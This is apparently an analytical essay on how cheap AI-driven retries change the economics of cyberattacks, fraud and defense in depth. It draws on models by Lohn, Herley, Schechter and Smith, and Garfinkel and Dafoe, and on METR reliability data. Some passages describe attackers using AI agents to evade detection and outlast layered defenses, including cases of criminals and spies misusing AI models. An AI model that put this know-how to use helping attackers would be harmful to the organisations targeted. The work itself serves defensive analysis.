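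Attacking more victims helps an attacker recover costs that are paid only once. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (2025) values an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and writing the exploit. An attacker who spends $10,000 developing an exploit and earns $10 per victim needs a thousand victims to break even. But this simple model doesn't include losses from failed attempts.

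### What an attacker can lose

The most immediate risk is that the defender notices the failure and shuts the attacker out. Suppose each failure has a chance x of ending the attack for good. The attacker either succeeds at once, or fails, escapes notice and starts again, so the chance P of ever getting in satisfies P = p + (1 − p)(1 − x)P. This gives

P = p / (p + (1 − p)x)

An attacker with a 5% success rate has a 92% chance of getting in within fifty tries if failures have no consequences. If one failure in twenty leads to a permanent block, the chance is only 51%, even with unlimited tries. If one failure in two leads to a block, the chance is under 10%.

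Attackers who are blocked can often move on to another target, but that target may be harder to attack. Lohn also points out that more attempts give defenders more chances to trace the attacker.

An attempt can also give away the exploit. *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?* (Schechter and Smith, 2003) models a thief who uses one unknown flaw to rob one organization after another. Each theft might expose the flaw and get it patched. In the simplest version of the model, where all victims are alike, the exploit is worth the average profit per theft divided by the chance of exposure. If each theft earns $200 on average and has a 1% chance of exposing the flaw, the thief can expect to use it 100 times and make $20,000. If the chance is 2%, the exploit is worth $10,000.

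Defenders can therefore halve the exploit's value by doubling the chance that they discover how the thief got in, even if they don't directly stop any thefts. In this model, successful thefts can also expose the flaw, so an attacker using a noisy AI agent could lose a valuable exploit even while the thefts were succeeding. The attacker loses less if victims install the patch slowly, as many owners of PHP servers did in October 2026.

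A thief who expects exposure can attack many victims at once, before a patch is ready. Schechter and Smith call this parallel theft. It adds risk because the thief has to make the same assumptions about every target, and many break-ins at once are harder to hide. Schechter and Smith assume that a thief caught through any one victim loses everything taken from all of them. If each extra target holds the same loot and adds 0.1 percentage points to that risk, the thief does best with about 500 targets and a 50% chance of losing it all. The assumption of total loss fits a thief who is still waiting for ransom payments better than one who has already sold the stolen data.

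Sometimes defenders find an exploit before attackers can use it widely. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminals had planned a mass attack using a flaw in a popular administration tool. The exploit bypassed the second step of the login. Google informed the tool's maker and thinks this may have prevented the attack. Its analysts were confident that AI had helped create the exploit, partly because the code included an invented severity score, an error that did not stop the exploit from working.

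Attackers can also lose servers and accounts. Google disabled those used for PROMPTSPY, malicious software that asks an AI model how to operate a victim's Android phone. But PROMPTSPY's makers had prepared for this by letting its operators replace the access keys and relay server remotely. Other criminals automatically create new AI accounts. So automation can make it easier to recover from failed attempts as well as to launch new ones.

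The last part of F is the risk that someone identifies the attacker. Econlib describes the economist Gary Becker's model of crime, in which the expected cost of punishment depends on its likelihood and severity. A 1 in 10,000 chance of a punishment that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid has an expected cost of $100. If only failed attempts carry this risk, it raises the success rate needed in the table from 0.1% to 9%. Criminals in a country that protects them may treat the risk as close to zero, although Lohn thinks they probably realize this protection has limits.

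### The intruder's dilemma

An attacker outside a network can often fail with little consequence, but once the attacker is inside, every failed action may lead to discovery. In TaoSecurity's *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (2009), the security specialist Richard Bejtlich used this to reverse the old saying that an intruder needs only one way in. That may be true, but afterwards the defender "only needs to detect one of the indicators of the intruder's presence" to start responding. He added that discovery becomes more likely as the intruder reaches more machines.

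AI errors therefore hurt an attacker more inside a network. Suppose each action has a 0.5% chance of setting off an alarm that somebody acts on. An expert who needs 100 actions would stay hidden 61% of the time, while an AI agent that needs 500 because most of its actions fail would stay hidden 8% of the time. This may be one reason the spies who used Claude in 2025 had people approve the riskiest steps.

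A failed attempt hurts the attacker only if somebody is watching. Bejtlich acknowledged that security teams often can't see enough because other departments own the computers. Mandiant found that some intruders in 2025 stayed hidden longer by settling in edge devices, the equipment between a company's network and the internet, which often lacks standard monitoring. The median time before discovery rose from 11 days to 14, partly because of long espionage operations. Espionage cases extended to 122 days, according to The National CIO Review's *Speed Access Reuse and Limited Visibility Define Recent Cyberattacks*. These figures leave out intruders whom nobody has found. Even when an alarm goes off, an analyst worn out by false alarms may close it.

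The argument also fails if the attacker finishes before anyone can respond. In TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), Bejtlich accepted that short visits and small thefts are harder to detect, but thought both were good for the defender. That makes sense if the attacker is a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year, but it is less reassuring if a thief can empty a smart contract in a single transaction.

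Ordinary break-ins have also become faster. Some criminals specialize in getting into networks and then hand their access to another group, which may install ransomware. The median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The second group still needs time to do damage, so the defender can limit the harm after the hand-off. But no analyst can read the first alert and disconnect the machine in 22 seconds. A defender who wants to prevent the hand-off therefore has to automate the response and accept that it will sometimes disconnect machines by mistake.

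### Why scammers want fewer replies

A failed email hurts a mass fraudster very little, since sending another costs almost nothing. But Herley (2012) argues in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* that scammers have good reason to fear false positives, meaning people they spend effort on who never pay.

Some scam emails promise a share of a fortune in return for help with moving it. Of those collected on one website, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned some other West African country, although the story is so well known that it puts most people off. Herley thinks this helps the scammers. Most of their work begins when someone replies, because they may have to write to that person many times. A more believable email would attract more replies, but too many would come from people who would eventually realize it was a scam. An absurd story gets replies mainly from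 the most gullible people.

Herley's condition for a profitable attack is another form of the break-even rule. If 1% of the people a scammer pursues will pay, the net gain from each payer must be at least 99 times the cost of a failure. When potential victims are rarer, the scammer must be more selective and misses more people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, reducing the share of potential victims from 10% of the population to 1% cuts the number of people defrauded by a factor of 24.

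AI could change this by making conversations cheaper. Suppose a successful fraud brings in $2,000 and following up a reply costs $50 of the scammer's time. To break even, the scammer needs one reply in 40 to lead to a payment. If an AI model does the writing for 50 cents, one in 4,000 is enough. Even if the model's mistakes drive away half of the people who would have paid, the scammer needs only one such person in 2,000 replies. Scammers could then afford to use more believable stories and have many more conversations that bring in nothing. Some costs would remain, though. Herley notes that emptying bank accounts requires people to move the money.

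A scammer can run out of money before succeeding, even if the scam is profitable on average. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and one in 500 brings in $20,000. The average attempt earns twice its cost, but someone with $10,000 can make only 500 attempts and has a 37% chance of losing everything without a success. Herley expects attackers with limited budgets to be much more cautious than the break-even rule requires. Such an attacker also can't tell whether a long run of failures is bad luck or a sign that the plan doesn't work.

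His explanation of the Nigerian story is still a hypothesis. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that he had no data on which emails succeed. Most of the emails may come from beginners who copy a familiar format and earn little, while a few better-written frauds make most of the money. But both kinds of scammers would still lose time on people who never pay.

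### One target, few chances

A spy who needs one particular ministry's files can't move on to an easier victim. Suppose the files are worth $1 million to the spy's government and each attempt costs $1,000. If a failed attempt loses only that $1,000, the spy breaks even with a success rate of 0.1%. If failure also warns the ministry and exposes methods worth $500,000, the spy needs a success rate of about 33% to break even.

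Spies can reduce these losses by working slowly. Lohn notes that attackers may delay parts of an operation so that defenders can't observe their methods and adapt. An AI agent that works quickly but makes many visible mistakes gives up some of that protection.

A government also has to consider whether the victim might respond with legal action, a cyberattack or a military strike. Lohn expects AI to have trouble judging which actions will provoke retaliation, especially if its training data comes mostly from the attacker's culture. He suggests that a government might demand greater reliability from AI than from human experts before delegating such decisions to it. But he adds that governments have sometimes attacked widely despite the risk, and that cyberattacks have a reputation for rarely leading to escalation.

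The spies who used Claude accepted its errors, but they had about 30 targets rather than one, so a few successes may have justified the effort.

### Slow attempts in the laboratory

Laboratory work takes days or weeks, uses up materials and depends on physical skill, so someone trying to misuse biology can't run thousands of attempts overnight. An early mistake can also spoil everything that follows, and a novice may not notice it.

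Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI helped beginners with such work. The few earlier hands-on studies had ten or fewer participants or were short. In the summer of 2025, Hong and colleagues gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that modeled parts of making a virus. They randomly assigned half to use AI models and the internet, and the rest to use only the internet.

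Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. Participants could try each task as often as they liked, but attempts were slow and they had only eight weeks. The retry formula doesn't much help someone who has time for only a few tries.

AI did help with some of the work. On growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of those without AI, though this difference could be due to chance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner on average. People with AI tended to get further through the tasks, even when they didn't finish.

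On another task, the models often gave wrong information. People with AI requested their first materials sooner than those without it, but were no more likely to request the right ones. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognize a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. An expert could reject the same answer before wasting a week on it.

The trial doesn't rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. From all the tasks combined, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may give fewer wrong answers or be better at helping novices notice their mistakes.

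The break-even rule is also of little use for predicting the behavior of someone who wants to cause harm rather than make money. Schechter and Smith modeled only thieves, who they assumed would avoid attacks likely to lose money, and excluded terrorists for this reason. Someone who values mass harm highly enough might go ahead despite a tiny chance of success. They would then be limited mainly by how many attempts they could complete and whether anyone stopped them first.

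## Can layers of imperfect defenses withstand very many retries?

An attacker who loses almost nothing by failing can try thousands or millions of times, and no single defense is likely to stop every attempt. Companies therefore use defense in depth, placing several defenses in sequence so that an attacker has to get past all of them. A stolen password might get an intruder into an employee's account, but antivirus software may block the intruder's tools, and restricted permissions may keep the account out of the customer database. Almost everyone in security recommends such layers, but according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "nobody says what a layer is worth".

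Lohn (2026) points out in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that worms and botnets already make huge numbers of attempts, but the attempts are so alike that a defense that stops one usually stops them all. He uses a quantitative model to examine what happens if AI makes every attempt different.

### What each layer adds

Suppose a system has n defenses, each of which fails to stop a given attempt with probability p. If the defenses fail independently of one another, an attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n. The chance L that at least one of N independent attempts gets through is then

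L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

This is the pass@k formula, with p^n as the per-attempt success rate.

Lohn's main example uses weak defenses that each fail 43% of the time. Ten of them keep the risk that any of five attempts succeeds at about 0.1%, and about 25 do the same for a million attempts. When the risk is small, it is roughly N × p^n for N attempts against n defenses that each fail with probability p. An attacker therefore needs 1/p times as many attempts, or about 2.3 times as many here, to offset each added defense.

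The defender can also make each layer stronger. The table shows how often, by Lohn's formula, each layer can fail if the total risk is to stay at 0.1%.

| Layers | Allowed failure rate, five attempts | Allowed failure rate, a million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.0000001% |
| 2 | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| 5 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 43% | 13% |
| 25 | 71% | 44% |

The top rows matter because many services on the open internet have only one or two layers. Lohn gives the example of a website that passes visitors' input to a database, where the only defenses may be a web application firewall and a check on what visitors type. Lohn also cites Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information on web servers. Users needed direct access to those servers to see their own data, so little else stood in an attacker's way. A single layer facing a million different attempts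 would need a failure rate of no more than one in a billion.

Defenses also count as layers only if an attacker has to get past them one after another. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues describe putting a separate AI defender on every machine as defense in depth, but an attacker who can reach ten machines directly needs only one of those defenders to fail. If each defense fails 43% of the time, ten in sequence let through about 0.02% of attempts, while ten on separate machines give the attacker a 99.6% chance of getting into at least one.

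### Delaying the attacker until somebody notices

Lohn calls the first strategy a blockade. Lohn's *Defense in Depth* (2019) describes the alternative, delay, in which no layer has to hold but each must slow the attacker enough for the defender to notice and expel them. With a password, a blockade depends on how likely the attacker is to guess it, and delay depends on how long the guessing takes.

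If breaking a layer takes time τ and the defender notices intruders at an average rate λ, an attacker has an e^(−λτ) chance of getting through one layer unnoticed and an e^(−λτn) chance of getting through all n. If breaking a layer takes as long as the defender takes on average to notice an intruder, λτ is 1 and the attacker gets through each layer unnoticed 37% of the time. With about 21 such layers, the chance that any of a million attempts gets through all of them unnoticed is about 0.1%.

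If AI speeds up both sides equally, λτ stays the same and the attacker fits more attempts into the same period. By Lohn's formula, 14 more layers would offset even a millionfold speedup. But if only the attacker gets faster, even a doubling of speed would lead to about 27 breaches on average in a million attempts against the 21 layers, and the defender would need 42 layers to get back to the original risk.

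Defenders can slow attackers down without AI, for example by locking accounts after several wrong passwords, limiting large file transfers or requiring a person to approve dangerous actions. In his earlier review, Lohn accepts that such delays may reduce productivity somewhat.

The 2019 paper also describes a less hopeful version of delay, in which defenders repair broken layers while attackers break others. If an attacker needs an hour to find and break a layer, and the defender needs ten hours to discover and repair it, about ten layers are broken at any time. Eleven layers would be enough against one attacker. But 100 attackers would keep about 1,000 layers broken, and the defender would need more than that because a layer that one attacker breaks is open to all the others. Lohn compares this to "playing whack-a-mole" and considers it untenable for organizations with many attackers.

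### Attackers who learn from each failure

In the blockade model, an attacker who gets past nine layers and fails at the tenth has to start over, but an AI agent that remembers what worked can continue from the tenth.

Suppose there are 15 layers and each stops 95% of attempts. An attacker who has to start again from the first layer after every failure needs about 33 quintillion (20^15) attempts on average. An attacker who keeps their progress needs about 20 attempts at each layer, or 300 in total. So layers alone can't keep out an attacker who keeps their progress, and the defender has to catch them during those 300 attempts.

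Of the 20 attempts at each layer, 19 fail on average, which makes 285 failures over 15 layers. In general, the average number of failures is n(1 − p)/p. If each has a chance u of going unnoticed, Lohn puts the chance that an attacker gets all the way in unnoticed at u^(n(1−p)/p). With N_A separate attackers, the risk of at least one breach is

L = 1 − (1 − u^(n(1−p)/p))^(N_A)

If the defender notices 5% of attempts, there is a 4.4% chance that at least one of 100,000 attackers succeeds. Doubling the number of layers cuts that chance to about 2 in 100 million, while doubling the number of attackers only raises it to 8.6%.

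These figures are too optimistic because the formula treats every attacker as having average luck. An attacker who breaks a layer on the first try has no failures there for anyone to notice, and most of the attackers who get in will be lucky ones like that. If d is the chance of noticing an attempt, the exact chance of breaking a layer before being caught is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

which is the earlier formula for an attacker whom any failure might shut out for good. Here it gives 51% per layer, compared with 38% if every attacker failed exactly 19 times. Over 15 layers, that makes an attacker's chance of success about 100 times higher. The last column, which is not in Lohn's paper, corrects for this.

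| Defenses and attackers | Risk by Lohn's formula | Risk when luck varies |
|---|---|---|
| 15 layers, 5% detection, 100,000 attackers | 4.4% | 99% |
| Twice as many attackers | 8.6% | 99.99% |
| Twice the detection rate | 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| Twice as many layers | 2 in 100 million | 0.02% |

Getting the risk down to about 4% takes 22 layers instead of 15. Lohn's broader point still holds, since one more layer roughly makes up for a doubling of attackers. But with the correction, attackers would almost certainly breach the 15-layer system in his example, which had looked fairly safe.

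In the model, each attacker also has to break every layer alone. Lohn leaves out sharing between attackers because they would worry about defenders listening in. That makes sense for rival criminals, but a single operator with hundreds of agents, like the PaperCut attacker, can pass everything one agent learns to the rest.

Whether sharing defeats the defender depends on what the defender repairs after detecting an intruder. Lohn assumes that the defender identifies and repairs every layer the intruder broke. If the defender only removes the agent it caught, the operator can send another to continue from the same layer, and would get in after about 300 attempts, losing about 14 agents. Repairing every broken layer may also stop other attackers who were using the same password or flaw. Lohn's model leaves out this benefit, so it is too pessimistic in that respect.

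There is little evidence on how often defenders would notice an AI agent's attempts. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in March 2026 that attacks by current models tended to be noisy and fairly easy to detect, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). But many tests of attacking agents don't measure detection. The UK's AI Security Institute tests agents on practice networks that have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The results indicate how well an agent gets through a series of steps when nobody is trying to catch it.

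Defensive products don't always raise an alarm either. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021) reports 112 test attacks on products that protect individual computers. More than half succeeded, and most of those triggered no alert. On this evidence, the 43% failure rate in Lohn's main example isn't too pessimistic.

### Do real defenses fail independently?

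All these results assume that layers fail independently. Lohn's 2019 paper relaxes this assumption by multiplying the failure rate of every layer after the first by a dependence factor f. If f is 1.5 and each layer alone fails 43% of the time, the defender needs 47 layers instead of 25 to withstand a million attempts. The paper concludes that the more often defenses fail together, the less adding more of them can make up for their individual weaknesses.

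Frei (2013), in *Correlation Of Detection Failures*, measured how often real security products miss the same exploits. NSS Labs, a security testing company, had run up to 1,711 known exploits against 37 products from 24 companies. Frei compared how many exploits got past both products in a pair with how many would have if the products had failed independently.

| Products tested | Missed by one product | Missed by two, if independent | Actually missed by two |
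|---|---|---|---|
| Protection for individual computers | 45.4% | 20.5% | 26.0% |
| Intrusion prevention systems | 5.6% | 0.29% | 0.77% |
| Firewalls, 2012 | 8.9% | 0.74% | 1.06% |
| Firewalls, 2013 | 4.0% | 0.15% | 0.87% |

A second product helped in every group, but usually by less than it would have if the products failed independently. Of 606 pairs, 554 let through more exploits than expected under independence, and only 19 blocked them all. Frei attributes this to companies relying on the same sources of information about threats and vulnerabilities.

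Eight of the 1,711 exploits, or 0.47%, got past all nine of the 2013 firewalls. That is about three times the share that two independent firewalls would have let through. An attacker who tested exploits on the same products beforehand, as Schell warned in 1979, could have used any of those eight to get past all nine.

Boggs, Du and Stolfo, in *Measuring Drive-by Download Defense in Depth*, found much less overlap. They followed links in spam emails to websites that install malicious software on visitors' computers. For each attack, they kept the email, web addresses, network traffic and installed files, so they could test over 40 products on the same attacks even when the products examined different evidence. On average, the products were only slightly more redundant than independent products would have been, and some pairs were less redundant.

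The best antivirus product missed 7 of the 36 groups of attacks, and the best service for spotting malicious web addresses missed 14. If their failures were independent, we would expect 2.7 groups to get past both, and three did. A spam filter caught all three. The researchers also sent 360 harmless copies of the emails to users, who clicked on 17. They found no significant link between the emails people fell for and the attacks the products missed, which suggests that people's caution can add a fairly independent layer.

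But 36 groups is a small sample, and the attacks were mass spam that mostly used well-known exploits. An attacker who chooses exploits that get past several products would face defenses that are less independent of each other. The products were also slow, recognizing on average 11 of the 36 groups at first and 27 after repeated scans over the following weeks. Late recognition can help staff find an intruder already inside, but it doesn't block the original attack.

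Even defenses with nothing in common can fail together if some attackers are much better than others. Suppose 999 in 1,000 attempts have a 43% chance of beating each layer, but the remaining one comes from an expert system with an 80% chance. The average failure rate barely changes, yet the chance that at least one of a million attempts gets through all 25 layers rises from under 0.1% to 98%. Lohn gives every defense the same failure rate and correctly calls this cautious, because uneven defenses with the same average let fewer attempts through, but differences in attacker skill increase the number that get through.

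### One flaw that opens every layer

In a common-mode failure, one cause defeats several defenses at once. Lohn's dependence factor doesn't fully capture this, because unless the factor is very large, enough extra layers still bring the risk as close to zero as the defender likes. Suppose instead that there is a chance c that a single flaw opens every layer. The total risk is then

c + (1 − c)L

If c, the chance that a shared flaw defeats every layer, is 1%, the risk can't fall below 1% however many layers the defender adds. Twenty-five of Lohn's weak layers would already bring it down to 1.07% against a million attempts, so a hundred more would lower it by only about 0.07 percentage points. Removing the shared flaw would reduce the risk much more.

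Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a flaw of this kind in the company network that Claude defended against another copy of Claude. The monitoring system still had its factory passwords and stored the defender's new passwords in plain text, which exposed the passwords that were keeping the attacker out.

Engineers in other fields have also seen layers of protection fail together. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that in the North American blackout of 2003, backup systems failed in the same way as the main ones because they were too similar. It adds that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have repeatedly found that redundant systems fail together more often than they would by chance. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) cites similar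 evidence from Knight and Leveson for software.

AI could make common-mode failures more likely if models with the same blind spots write a company's software, test it and watch the network. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues in which programs written by different AI models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with five independent ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also cites evidence that models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. Using different models still helped, so a company is better off with a reviewing model from a different developer than with a second copy of the same model.

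The attacker's attempts may be less independent too. If one model generates a million attempts, many will fail for the same reason, as repeated tries at the same programming problem did. N in Lohn's formula is then smaller than the number of attempts. The 2019 paper argues that similarity among attackers helps defenders more than similarity among defenses hurts them, though that depends on how similar the attackers are and how similar the defenses are.

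### Layers that stop the wrong people

A legitimate user also has to get past every layer. If each layer wrongly stops 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, 25 layers together stop 22% of them. To keep the total at 1%, each layer could wrongly stop only about one harmless action in 2,500. Lohn's paper doesn't calculate this effect, but it warns that many defenses may be hard to use together if each one slows computers down, annoys users or adds expense.

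Layers let the defender use unreliable tools against attackers, but each added layer can also wrongly stop more legitimate actions. If all 25 layers wrongly stopped the same 1% of actions, the company would lose only that 1%, but detectors that similar would probably miss many of the same attacks.

Lohn suggests that AI could reduce the conflict by checking alerts, which would let defenders set stricter thresholds without overwhelming their staff. This works only if the AI quickly releases harmless actions and rarely releases an attack. If harmless actions are held up, employees may look for ways around the defenses. Someone who can't finish a report on the office network might email it to a home computer, where none of the 25 layers protects it.

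A new layer can also introduce new flaws. Wolff (2016), in *Perverse Effects in Defense of Computer Systems*, argues that more defenses are not always better, because defenses interact and adding them can create unforeseen vulnerabilities. Suppose each new layer has a 0.1% chance of containing a flaw that opens the whole system. Against a million attempts, with layers that each fail 43% of the time, the risk is lowest with 24 layers, at about 2.5%. With 50 layers, it would be almost 5%, nearly all of it from flaws in the layers themselves.

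## Does more reliable AI shift the advantage to defenders?

Layers, limits and reviews help defenders cope with AI that is often wrong, and defenders might need fewer of them if AI were more reliable. bulutmf expects AI to help attackers first and defenders later.

One reason to expect attackers to benefit first is that every rise in the AI's success rate makes their attacks cheaper. An attacker who pays c per attempt pays an average of c/p per success, where p is the success rate. A company that has someone review every AI-written patch is limited by the reviewer's time. Suppose the reviewer can read 20 patches a day and never misjudges one. If half the AI's patches are good, the reviewer approves ten a day. At 90% the reviewer approves 18, and at 99% just under 20, so the last improvement adds fewer than two patches a day. The company gains much more only when it trusts the AI enough to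 stop reviewing.

Lohn describes four levels that AI might reach, and considers how each would affect attackers and defenders.

| Level | What AI can do | Possible gain for defenders | Possible gain for attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Speed up skilled people, who guide it and check its work | Faster patch writing and alert sorting | Faster exploit writing |
| Reliable and independent | Do common, well-documented tasks unsupervised | Clearing long lists of overdue patches | Agents that choose their own actions inside isolated networks |
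| Expert | Plan and carry out unfamiliar work with few errors | Predicting whether an update will cause trouble elsewhere | Top-level skills for many more groups |
| Hard limits | Surpass every human expert, within the limits of mathematics and computing power | Designing systems that are provably secure | Breaking encryption that experts only believe to be hard to break |

AI's skills don't have to advance through these levels at the same pace. In 2025, Lohn described a possible future in which AI finds vulnerabilities with an expert's originality but still writes unreliable code. The evidence from 2026 looks somewhat similar. Mythos Preview was far better than its predecessor at writing exploits, while many patches from even the best agents failed closer checks. Attackers may therefore get expert help before defenders get AI they can leave unsupervised.

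### When both sides search harder

A second argument for the same order comes from *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), in which Garfinkel and Dafoe ask what happens when attackers and defenders both invest more. They compare defense to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is much less than half as useful as a whole one, because the attacker can go around it.

For software, they suppose that a system has N unknown flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

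S = A(N − D)/N

as long as neither side has found more than all N. With 1,000 flaws, if each side finds 100, the attacker has 90 usable ones. If each finds 500, the attacker has 250, the highest number possible when both sides search equally hard. After that, the number falls, and it reaches zero when the defender has found everything. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat better search tools as extra investment by both sides, so AI would help attackers first and defenders later. Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian followed the same course when AI multiplied their testing hours.

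The formula simplifies by assuming that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, that nobody adds new flaws during the period, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the basic pattern held under reasonable changes to these assumptions. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated tools might increase this overlap, which could offset the attacker's early gain.

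The formula also treats every flaw the defender finds as closed. With unreliable patches or slow installation, that is too generous. If only a share g of the defender's discoveries end up closed in time, the formula becomes

S = A(1 − gD/N)

The last two columns of this table use that extension, which is not in the 2019 paper.

| Flaws each side finds, out of 1,000 | Usable by the attacker if every fix works | If 90% work | If 50% work |
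|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90 | 91 | 95 |
| 500 | 250 | 275 | 375 |
| 900 | 90 | 171 | 495 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100 | 500 |

When both sides find the same number of flaws, the attacker's total peaks once each has found N/(2g) of them. If half the fixes or fewer work (g ≤ 1/2), better searching keeps raising that total until both sides have found every flaw. In the study by Yu and colleagues, only about 52% of the AI patches that passed the usual tests were correct. If a defender installed such patches without further checks, the attacker's total would rise until both sides had found about 96% of the flaws. So defenders can't rely on better bug finding alone to bring about the second phase.

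The number of usable flaws is also an imperfect measure of danger, because an attacker who needs only one is nearly as well off with 90 as with 250. The decline may not protect anyone until almost no usable flaws are left.

Some attacks may never reach a defensive phase. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of missiles fired at a warship. The ship can't fill the sky with interceptors, so if both sides double their missiles, the expected number of hits doubles too. Deceptive emails, which they leave for later work, look more like missiles than like software flaws because defenders can't use up the supply. If a filter stops 99% of these emails and AI lets attackers send ten times as many, ten times as many get through unless the filter improves.

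### Is AI becoming more reliable?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed on about half of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

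The GPT-5 figures below come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, and the others from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data.

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
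| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |

Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew about fivefold and the 80% horizon nearly threefold. This would favor attackers, who can use AI on tasks where it succeeds only half the time if they can recognize a success. But the difference may be partly noise. METR measured GPT-5 on an older set of tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Over a longer period, METR finds very similar trends in the 50% and 80% horizons, and it expects the same at higher success rates.

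A defender who lets AI act alone may care more about the length of task it can complete with 99% reliability. METR doesn't report this 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. Fitting METR's type of curve to the two published points and extending it to 99% gives a horizon of about 80 seconds for GPT-5.2, 45 seconds for Claude Opus 4.5 and 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6.

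These guesses are too rough to rank the models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a simple curve fits poorly where this calculation relies on it. Even so, a model that often succeeds at tasks that take people half a day may succeed almost every time only on very short ones.

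By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks and reported that these capabilities were also "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment. METR's staff judged that none of the AI-designed evaluations were useful.

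That gap could affect the balance between attack and defense. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a program can check the result, such as whether an exploit opens a file. It is harder to train a model this way to decide whether a midnight database copy is theft. Defenders also have checkable tasks, such as reproducing crashes, but many of their riskiest decisions depend on judgment.

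### Does consistency improve as fast as ability?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, and GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Accuracy rose steadily over the two years, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible gains on GAIA.

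Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the success rate on one task over five runs. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The models' scores remained low, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The researchers suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a problem, so their results vary more.

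However, an agent with a lower consistency score can still be better for defenders. Suppose an old agent always succeeds on half its tasks and always fails on the rest. A new agent still always succeeds on the first half, and succeeds 80% of the time on the second. The consistency score falls from 1 to 0.68, but the average success rate rises from 50% to 90%, and the share of tasks completed correctly five times in a row rises from 50% to 66%. The new agent is better on both measures that matter to a user, although its failures are harder to predict.

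If a company wants people to check only the doubtful cases, it needs an agent that can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong. An agent that is right about 90% of alerts and reports 90% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated, but staff can't tell from its confidence which 10% are wrong. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were better at estimating their overall success rate. On the GAIA benchmark, however, they were no better at identifying which of their answers were wrong, and some of the newest were worse.

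Models also handled broken tools well, but some did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. The study didn't test wording chosen by attackers, and neither benchmark covers security, so a security agent could be more or less reliable than these results suggest. Models did break the rules less often in τ-bench, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to give them permission to act.

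Rabanser and colleagues accept that an AI with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly reliable. Until then, they argue, the reliability an agent needs should depend on how much it does alone. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can be a good assistant to someone who checks its work, but unacceptable if no one does.

### Attackers get better AI too

A more reliable model also makes fewer mistakes when it attacks. This may help most the attackers who need to avoid detection. If the success rate rises from 5% to 50%, a criminal who can retry freely needs two tries on average instead of 20. That saves money but may not change what the criminal can do. A spy who would be caught after a few failures, however, may be able to attack targets they couldn't before.

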